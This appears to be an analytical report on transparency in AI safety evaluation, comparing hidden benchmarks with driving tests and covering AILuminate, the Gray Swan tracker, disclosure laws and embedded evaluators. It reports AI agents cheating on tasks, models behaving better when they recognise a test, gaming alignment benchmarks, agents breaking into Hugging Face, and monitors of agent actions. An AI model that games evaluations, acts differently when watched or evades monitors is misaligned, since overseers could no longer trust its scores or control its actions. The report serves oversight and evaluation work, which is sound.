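| 2012/13 | 66.7% | 85.3% |

The multiple-choice pass rate fell by 4 points over the two years. The pass rate for hazard perception, which the change did not affect, fell by 1 point among the same candidates. If the 1-point fall means the candidates were slightly weaker, the new questions may explain about 3 of the 4 points.

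Even that estimate probably overstates the effect of secrecy. More than half of the fall had happened by the end of 2011/12, although only the last ten weeks of that year came after the change. For those weeks to explain all of that year's fall, their pass rate would have had to be about 12 points below the 2010/11 rate, but the rate for the whole of 2012/13 was only 4 points below it. Perhaps the first candidates to face the new questions did unusually badly, or perhaps the decline began before the change. The new wording could also have lowered scores even if the agency had kept publishing the questions.

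The pass rate fell further over the longer term, but that fall has too many possible causes to show the effect of secrecy. Auto Express' *Theory test pass rate drops to lowest level in a decade* reports that the overall pass rate fell 18 points, from 65.4% in 2008/09 to 47.4% in 2018/19. The agency added questions about a hypothetical driving scenario in 2009, refreshed the question list in 2013, banned interpreters in 2014 and replaced the filmed hazard clips with computer-generated ones in 2015. It also cut the price of the test by a quarter, which may have encouraged people to try before they were ready.

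### Whether driving tests make roads safer

A lower pass rate may mean that fewer people pass by memorising answers. It says nothing about how well the successful candidates drive.

The best British evidence concerns hazard perception. *20 years of the theory test making roads safer* (2016), a government announcement, estimates that this part of the test reduced accidents, other than low-speed ones, by 11% during new drivers' first year, but it doesn't explain the calculation. If the estimate is right, the benefit came from testing a skill that drivers use on the road, and it doesn't depend on whether the multiple-choice questions were secret.

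An article in Vice argues that American driving tests achieve nothing. Rebecca Weast, who studies driver safety at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, looked for good research on whether the tests improve road safety and found none. The article's most relevant evidence is from California, which allowed undocumented immigrants to get licences in 2015 and issued more than 600,000 in the first year. Vehicle registrations suggested that nearly all the new licence holders had already been driving. Researchers found no measurable change in crash rates.

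That study shows that passing the test did little to change the habits of people who already drove. It can't show what would happen if beginners could start driving without preparing for a test. The article also cites a trial of driving lessons, rather than of the test, in DeKalb County, Georgia, which randomly assigned about 16,000 teenagers to one of two driving courses or to none. An early analysis found that training reduced traffic tickets, but a later one found 8% more crashes in the trained group.

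The evidence on driving tests is therefore mixed, and there is less of it than one would expect for something so familiar. Part of the difficulty is that a driving test measures what people can do with an examiner beside them, and drivers who know the speed limit may still ignore it the following week. AI evaluators face the same gap between capability and behaviour. A model that recognises a test may behave more carefully during it than in later use, as a learner may drive carefully only while the examiner is in the car.

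### Why uncertainty can discourage gaming

Even if a test measures the right thing, people can prepare for it in the wrong way. Random scoring weights, as in Ederer, Holden and Meyer, can discourage this.

Suppose a developer has ten weeks to improve a chatbot, and each week of work adds one point to the chatbot's quality at either refusing dangerous requests or helping people in crisis. If the evaluator announces that refusals count for 60% of the score and crisis conversations for 40%, the developer will spend all ten weeks on refusals. That raises the score by 6 points, compared with 5 for dividing the time equally.

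Now suppose the evaluator says it will toss a coin after the work is finished. Heads means weights of 90% and 10%, and tails means the reverse. Ten weeks on refusals will earn either 9 points or 1, while five weeks on each task will earn 5 points for certain. Both plans average 5 points, but a risk-averse developer prefers the certain result. If the value of a score is its square root, so that each extra point matters less than the last, the gamble is worth (3 + 1)/2, or 2, and the certain score is worth about 2.24.

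Publishing equal weights, which may seem simpler, fails if the developer finds one task easier. Suppose each week on refusals adds 1.2 points instead of 1. With equal weights, concentrating on refusals earns 6 points and dividing the time earns 5.5. An evaluator who knew about this advantage could offset it by lowering the weight on refusals, but developers usually know more about their own strengths than evaluators do. With the coin toss, the risk-averse developer would still prefer to divide its time, because it values the even split at about 2.34 and the gamble at about 2.19.

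This result assumes that the developer dislikes risk. A developer that cares only about its average score would take the gamble, which now averages 6 points instead of 5.5. One determined to top a leaderboard might also prefer the gamble, since a middling score never wins. Hidden weights are therefore more promising for a test that companies want to avoid failing than for one they want to win.

Braverman and Garg (2020), whose work Truong and colleagues also use, study randomness in the result itself. In their model, people can pay to change how they look to a classifier, a rule that sorts them into groups such as pass and fail. Braverman and Garg measure efficiency as the classifier's accuracy minus what people spend on these changes, and show that the most efficient classifier must include some randomness.

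Suppose a chatbot needs 80 points to pass, and passing is worth $1 million to its developer. If the chatbot scores 78, the developer would pay up to $1 million for two more points, however superficial the improvement. If the chance of passing instead rose steadily from 0% at 70 points to 100% at 90, those two points would raise it from 40% to 50% and be worth only $100,000. Drawing new hidden questions for each test has a similar effect, because the developer can't predict the chatbot's exact score.

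One drawback is that a chatbot with 78 points now has a 40% chance of passing when it should fail. The benefit also disappears if the developer can keep trying. If the results are independent, five attempts give that chatbot a 92% chance of passing at least once. Driving tests have the same weakness, because learners in most places can retake them until they pass. Repeated attempts also leak information about a hidden test, as happened with FrontierMath and Chatbot Arena, and Truong and colleagues cite work showing that developers could pool their results to infer what the test contains. Braverman and Garg thought that keeping a classifier secret was impractical because information about it would leak over time.

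If the two extra points reflect a safer chatbot, the evaluator should want the developer to pay for them, and a clear public target would encourage that. Secrecy helps when the cheapest way to gain points has little to do with safety. Truong and colleagues apply these models to AI by analogy and do not measure how AI companies respond to hidden tests.

### Public design in admissions and face recognition

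Britain's driving theory test now has the public design and hidden content that Truong and colleagues recommend for AI benchmarks. Their own examples include NIST's Face Recognition Vendor Test and the SAT, an American university admissions test.

The College Board, which owns the SAT, keeps the current questions confidential but publishes detailed specifications. It also reports how well scores predict university grades for different demographic groups. Most AI safety tests lack this kind of evidence. A comparable study would check whether chatbots with better safety scores cause less harm once people use them. The College Board has a stake in its own findings, but outside testing specialists also review the SAT, and critics can argue about the predictions without seeing any questions.

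NIST tests companies' face recognition software on images the companies never see. It publishes each product's error rates and reports on problems such as differences in accuracy by race, age and sex. Companies and government agencies trust the results partly because NIST has no product to promote.

Face recognition is also easier to score, because two photographs either show the same person or they don't. It is harder to decide whether a chatbot's answer about medication is dangerous. Someone has to define what counts as a bad answer, and companies may disagree with the rules as well as the scores.

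### How AILuminate works

AILuminate is an attempt at such rules. MLCommons, a nonprofit industry association, built it with the AI Verify Foundation, which develops open tools for testing AI. In *AILuminate*, Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025) describe version 1.0, which tests general-purpose chatbots in English. They intend part of their standard as a minimum for all models in all regions and expect some companies to be stricter.

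The standard covers 12 hazards in three groups:

| Group | Hazards |
|---|---|
| Physical | Violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, indiscriminate weapons |
| Nonphysical | Nonviolent crimes, intellectual property, defamation, hate, privacy |
| Contextual | Specialised advice, sexual content |

Whether a contextual hazard applies depends on the product. Erotic writing may be the purpose of one chatbot but unacceptable in one made for children, so a company can leave out contextual categories that don't apply to its product.

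The public rules set out what each category allows. A chatbot may describe how bank robberies happen but may not encourage one, though a robber in a story may encourage an accomplice. It may repeat common knowledge unless the user shows harmful intent, but it may not turn obscure facts into a plan for a crime. Developers can read these rules before the test, just as a learner driver can read the Highway Code.

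Three outside suppliers wrote the prompts. MLCommons randomly drew two sets of 12,000 from the same collection, each with 1,000 prompts per hazard. Developers can use the practice set to look for problems, and MLCommons grades with the official set. A tenth of the practice set is public and developers can request the rest, but the official set is confidential. MLCommons also holds prompts in reserve to replace official ones and to watch for signs that developers have trained to the test.

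Both sets come from the same collection, so MLCommons could publish a chatbot's scores on each and compare them. A much better score on the practice prompts would be a warning sign, as with the published and reserved halves of a behaviour test. If the chatbot gives unacceptable answers to about 5% of prompts, a difference of about 0.8 percentage points between the sets would be large enough to detect reliably.

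In each set, some prompts imitate a naive user who directly asks for something harmful. Others imitate a user with some knowledge of AI safety, who might claim to be a researcher. Neither kind imitates an expert who studies each refusal and tries again, and every test conversation ends after one prompt and one reply.

Several language models grade the answers, so that no single developer's model can determine the result. Some are open models with extra training for this task, and others are general models with special instructions. People check a small share of the grades. MLCommons keeps the exact combination of models secret because a developer could otherwise run the same graders on its chatbot's answers, block every answer they marked unsafe and get a perfect score, while the chatbot remained unsafe in ways the graders don't detect.

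This is a good reason for hiding part of the scoring rule, but outsiders then can't check the graders for the kind of errors OpenAI's grader made with Claude. Ghosh and colleagues name several public safety filters they considered, including Meta's LlamaGuard, so a determined developer could build a fair imitation of the graders.

MLCommons uses the verdicts to grade the chatbot overall and on each hazard, with five possible grades from Poor to Excellent. A buyer can understand the overall grade, and a developer can use the hazard grades to see what needs work.

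### What a good grade leaves out

An Excellent grade depends on what the rules count as a violation. For medical, legal, financial and election advice, graders check whether an answer contains advice and, if so, whether it includes a disclaimer. They don't check whether the advice is correct. A chatbot could recommend the wrong dose of a medicine, tell the user to consult a doctor and pass. A developer who reads the public standard could reduce violations by adding disclaimers everywhere, without improving the advice. Hiding the prompts doesn't prevent this, because the developer only needs to know the public rule.

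A chatbot that refused every prompt would also break none of these rules, so MLCommons would need to measure unnecessary refusals separately, as Anthropic recommends.

The number of prompts also limits what a grade can show. If a chatbot gives no unacceptable answers to 1,000 prompts about one hazard, its true failure rate on such prompts could still be as high as about 0.3%. At that rate, a million similar requests would produce about 3,000 failures.

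*Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) reports that the team behind version 0.5, an earlier version of MLCommons' AILuminate benchmark, found a series of flaws that could create a false sense of safety. More than 100 researchers and engineers worked on AILuminate to fix them, and over the following months they found many more, including some with no known remedy. To MLCommons' credit, these flaws are publicly known.

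The organisation is less independent than a government examiner. Its board includes companies and academics. Staff from Google, Meta and NVIDIA, which all build AI models, helped write the paper on AILuminate. Their expertise is useful, and the open working group makes it harder for one company to control the rules. But companies that expect to take a test share an interest in keeping it easy enough to pass. Getting the prompts from outside suppliers reduces this problem, but not for the definitions of a violation.

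### Testing models without waiting for an application

An AI evaluator, unlike a driving examiner, can test a released product without waiting for an application. On 1 December 2026, Gray Swan, a security company founded by researchers from Carnegie Mellon University, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a service that does this. It covers 17 benchmarks and has reports on 78 models. The company publishes the results and lets others reuse the data, but it keeps the benchmark items private so that they stay out of training sets.

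Many of the attacks come from public competitions. In November, 4,508 people tried to make 26 models break their rules, and about 2.8% of their 5.7 million attempts succeeded. The competitions give Gray Swan a steady supply of new attacks, including some from the patient experts whom AILuminate leaves out.

iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports how often AI agents cheated to complete ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. With only 25 scenarios, small differences between models may depend on which situations Gray Swan chose, but only a very unusual selection would produce a gap of 50 points.

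The percentages for chemical weapons and prompt injection measure different things. For chemical weapons, the tracker gives the chance that one attempt gets past a model's safeguards, which is 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, someone who tried 15 times would succeed about 59% of the time against Neon and 19% against Astra. For prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, the scores in iAfrica's report already account for 15 attacks, so a score of 2.3% is much more impressive there than on the chemical test.

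Gray Swan has commercial ties to the companies it judges. It offers AI developers private evaluations whose findings they can cite in their own reports (*The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*). Gray Swan (2026) says it funds its own public tests, controls the findings and publishes a conflict-of-interest policy. It also developed 12 of the 17 benchmarks with NVIDIA. The early results give little sign of favouritism towards NVIDIA, whose Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst on prompt injection, with attackers succeeding 94.3% of the time. Outsiders still can't see whether the private items are fair to developers that don't buy Gray Swan's services.

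Zico Kolter, the company's co-founder, hopes the tracker will start a "race to the top" on safety. Its public scores give developers who do badly a reason to improve. However, the tracker compares models but doesn't license them, so a model that ranks last can stay on sale.

### Where the comparison with drivers breaks down

Unless they test in a closed environment, AI examiners have to replace their questions faster than driving examiners do, because developers can keep every prompt they receive, while learner drivers forget most of the questions.

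An AI model can also change much more after a test than a driver does. OpenAI rolled out its sycophantic update to GPT-4o in two days, and a certificate for the previous version would not have applied to the new one. The same model can also appear in many products, each with different instructions, tools and filters. Ghosh and colleagues therefore describe AILuminate's grades as results for a particular system. A company that builds a medical chatbot on a model with a good grade still has to test the chatbot itself.

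AI systems are easier to retest than drivers because software can send a new version 12,000 prompts and grade the answers automatically. But if MLCommons did that after every update, it would expose its official prompts each time. It could instead run a small random selection of prompts after minor updates and save the full test for major ones, though the smaller tests would give less precise results.

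Setting the pass mark may be the hardest part. Governments decide what a driver has to know, and most people have a fair idea of what competent driving looks like. AILuminate has grades, but a grade becomes a baseline only when someone with authority decides which one a chatbot needs before release. Some risks don't yet have a measurement on which to set a pass mark. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might undermine human control. She adds that when companies report good scores on alignment benchmarks, it is hard to tell whether training merely taught the models to game the benchmarks. An official pass mark on such a test could make a weak measurement look authoritative.

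The same worry applies to how companies use a pass. Most people have met bad drivers with valid licences, so few treat a licence as proof of good driving. Buyers have less experience with AI and may take an Excellent grade more literally, especially in an advertisement that omits the accompanying report. Ghosh and colleagues warn that "no evaluation system can guarantee safety". MLCommons could make that warning harder to ignore by requiring anyone who advertises a grade to state the system's version, the test date, the number of attempts and that each conversation lasted only one reply.

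## What companies must disclose about their internal tests

MLCommons and Gray Swan can test a chatbot from outside by sending it prompts, but this doesn't show them how much of a company's research its own AI does, because that evidence is in the company's records. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show this either, and calls for direct evidence from inside AI companies. Outsiders have good reason to want this evidence, because if AI systems start building better successors with little human help, their abilities could grow faster than anyone can test them.

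### Anthropic's automation index

In September 2026 Anthropic published a measure of this kind, the R&D Automation Index. By this measure, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development work, up from less than 1% in February. Epoch AI devised the scale, which Raj explains in *AI is now building AI*. It runs from 0 (no AI) to 5 (no human). At level 3 the AI "collaborates", doing large pieces of work under close direction. At level 4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

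IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology site, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories. Claude investigated how staff carried out the tasks and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude grader assigned the levels.

Outsiders therefore know what the index measures and roughly how Anthropic calculates it. They knew less about an earlier claim that Anthropic's staff had become four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* complains that the public had virtually no information about the survey behind that number.

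But outsiders can't check the ratings. Suppose Claude really leads 20% of the work and collaborates on another 70%. If the grader wrongly counts a tenth of the collaborative work as led by Claude, the published figure will be 27%. The weighting also matters, because Claude could lead a quarter of all tasks even if those tasks take up much less than a quarter of researchers' time. If Anthropic rated both months the same way, the rise since February is more convincing than the figure itself, because modest grading errors could not produce a 25-point jump.

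It is unclear whether Anthropic would prefer the number to be too high or too low, because a high figure promotes Claude but also adds to fears about the technology. An outside engineer could resolve much of the doubt by re-rating a random sample of the tasks under a confidentiality agreement. With a sample of 400, the margin of error would be about 4 points either way.

The monitoring figures Anthropic released at the same time are harder to interpret. In August, an automatic monitor that checks the actions of the company's agents blocked over 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. Another system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reach a human. The low blocking rate could mean that the agents rarely try anything dangerous or that the monitor misses most of the dangerous actions they try. To tell which, readers would need to know how often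 the monitor catches harmful actions that testers have planted.

### Results before and after safeguards

Developers publish most of their internal safety results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. OpenAI also has a safety evaluations hub, a web page it opened in May 2025 and said it would update periodically. The hub shows how well several models refuse harmful requests, resist jailbreaks, avoid inventing facts, and follow the developer's instructions over the user's. Readers can compare models without searching through several system cards.

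The hub's scores describe how models behave after safety training. They don't show what a model could do if somebody got around that training, and a low rate of harmful answers has two very different explanations:

| | Dangerous tasks completed without safeguards | With safeguards | Share the safeguards stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4% | 2% | 50% |
| Model B | 80% | 2% | 97.5% |

These invented models look identical if their developers publish only the results with safeguards. Model A is safe mainly because it lacks the ability to do harm. Model B depends almost entirely on its safeguards, so a new jailbreak could make it 40 times as dangerous. Publishing only the results without safeguards would also mislead, because it would hide how well Model B's safeguards work for ordinary users.

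"Without safeguards" also needs a definition. A developer can switch off the filters around a model and still be testing a model that has learned to refuse. A useful system card would state which filters were on and whether the testers had a version without refusal training.

System cards also come out too late to show what is happening inside a company, because developers use new models internally before releasing them and never release some of them. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, describes how this affected estimates of Anthropic's progress. One of the company's system cards included an estimate that its models were improving at about 1.7 times their earlier rate. When later analysis included recent internal models, the estimate rose to about 1.9 times.

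### What the laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It places the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a framework explaining how they test for catastrophic risks. With each new model, they must also publish summaries of those risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. The law does not require them to publish test questions, graders or transcripts.

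A company may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. A trade secret is, broadly, information that is valuable because competitors don't have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to hide. That could describe almost any good internal test. But the company must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing that material, and keep the full text for five years. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the state could check for them by comparing the full text with the public version.

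California requires large developers to send its Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. The public has no right to see these summaries under the state's records law. The summaries partly fill the gap that system cards leave, although the office gets only summaries too.

The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice requires more detail about the tests. Signing it is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Before putting one of the most capable models on the European market, a signatory gives the EU's AI Office a report on how it ran and scored its evaluations, along with the results. The report includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the office can ask for more.

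Five random samples would probably reveal that a test has broken tasks if many of them are broken, but could easily miss the problem if few are. If 30% of the tasks were broken, as OpenAI estimated for SWE-bench Pro, the samples would include at least one broken task about 83% of the time. If 10% were broken, the chance would be 41%. The public sees much less than the AI Office does. Signatories publish a summary if it is needed to assess or reduce the risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken their safeguards.

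New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it largely follows California's model, in which developers publish frameworks and summaries with redactions, but it gives them 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in most Californian cases. The version the legislature passed in 2025 was stricter about tests and required developers to keep records detailed enough for a third party to repeat the testing procedure.

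Illinois' SB 315 relies more on inspection and requires annual independent audits from 2028. An auditor with access to the test records could find a broken grader or a missing result that a summary would not reveal. The public would still depend on what the auditor was allowed to report.

| Rule | Test content | Method and results | Who receives the most detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Not required | Summaries | The public, except on internal use |
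| EU code | Samples | Detailed report | The AI Office |
| New York RAISE Act | Not required | Summaries | The public, except on internal use |
| Illinois SB 315 | Depends on the auditor's access | Depends on the auditor's access | The auditor |

All four rules deal mainly with severe risks from the largest developers. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The update that made GPT-4o flatter users would not have met that definition, so the law would not have required OpenAI to disclose that it had no release test for sycophancy. None of the four rules requires Cursor to publish its coding tasks or a support company to publish its refund conversations.

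### One risk report, two versions

Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 shows how much a public version can leave out. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares it with the private version, which Anthropic gave to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The public version said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below two and said it was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

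The public sentence was compatible with the private estimate but left out the uncertainty, which mattered to anyone asking how close the company was to a doubling. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. It also found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anyone who read only the public version would have had little reason to suspect this.

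METR published its own assessment on the same day. It had spent about 11 weeks studying scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing power, and staff surveys, and had interviewed around 15 people. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

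METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could tell readers that there were redactions and which conclusions depended on them, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

The main evidence that remained public was Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines benchmarks into one score. That score had risen at about 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Under other reasonable assumptions about task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Anthropic's version uses hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, so even the public part of the argument relies on tests readers can't inspect.

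### What redaction protects and what it hides

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that details of what was driving the speedup were commercially sensitive and would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about.

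This is a better argument than the usual appeal to trade secrets because it gives the public a reason to want secrecy too. Since the commercial and safety reasons support the same decision here, outsiders can't easily tell which one led to a particular redaction. The argument is strongest for training methods and weaker for the size of the speedup, the number of people surveyed or the agreement between graders, from which a rival would learn little about how to train a model.

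Critics suspect that redactions also hide weak testing, and METR has found weak evidence in Anthropic's reports before. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR (2026) agreed but thought the report's evidence inadequate. The report relied heavily on a staff survey, which METR criticised for its small sample and its framing. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) reports that 16 people responded. METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

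The survey covered only 16 people, so one wrongly counted answer is 6% of the sample. METR could find the mistake because Anthropic had shared non-public material with it, and METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report. The case supports the critics' suspicion that a confident summary can rest on weak evidence. It also shows that confidential review can reveal this problem without full publication.

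Redactions are not always excessive. METR (2025) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report, on the risk of sabotage by its models, and found the redactions justified on balance and accurately marked. It didn't endorse the November 2026 redactions in the same way. According to Brinsa, METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". thezvi praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation but wanted fewer redactions, and suggested that Congress should obtain the full report.

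### Evaluators inside the companies

If the public can't see the evidence from internal tests, it matters who can. On 12 September 2026, two months after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which includes a pledge to use external auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force.

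Anthropic moved first. In October it began giving a METR team employee-like access, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which also names SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators. METR's access is separate from its study of the speedup, which began earlier.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo Research will assess whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment tests.

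In December this work had just begun, and the access fell short of Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the evaluators could read OpenAI's internal Slack and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. If someone outside an approved list contacts Apollo, its team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This might deter an employee worried about a badly run test from contacting Apollo. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

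Evaluators also need time to use their access. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI gave three outside researchers, two of them from METR, a total of six days on site. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the researchers had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. They described the agents as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) Apollo will have six people and four months, which should allow a closer look.

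Even when a company can't rewrite an outside evaluator's conclusions, it may influence which evidence the evaluator publishes. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the companies decided which non-public evidence METR could disclose, but METR kept control of the text. Apollo's terms, quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, let OpenAI request redactions of confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

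A stricter rule applies to information from OpenAI's staff, which Apollo can publish only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that the company skipped a test before a release. If OpenAI won't confirm this and Apollo finds no record of it, Apollo can't publish what the engineer said. It may report that OpenAI declined to confirm the information and that this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also gives the company considerable power over the evidence that written records are least likely to contain.

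In September, more than 100 researchers and others had tried to settle such questions in an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They wanted evaluators to have full editorial control, disclose the terms of their access, and accept no payment that depends on their findings. They also wanted evaluators to have no other significant commercial business with the developer. Accenture may find that last condition difficult to meet, because it helps companies and governments deploy AI. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years, and that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation.

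METR avoids part of the problem by accepting no payment for its risk assessments. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR is funded by donations, although AI companies give it free access to their models. METR still depends on those companies for the material it studies, and under a voluntary arrangement, a company that dislikes a report can decline to invite the evaluator back. Compulsory audits like those in Illinois stop developers from going without an auditor, but a developer that could choose its own might still look for a lenient one.
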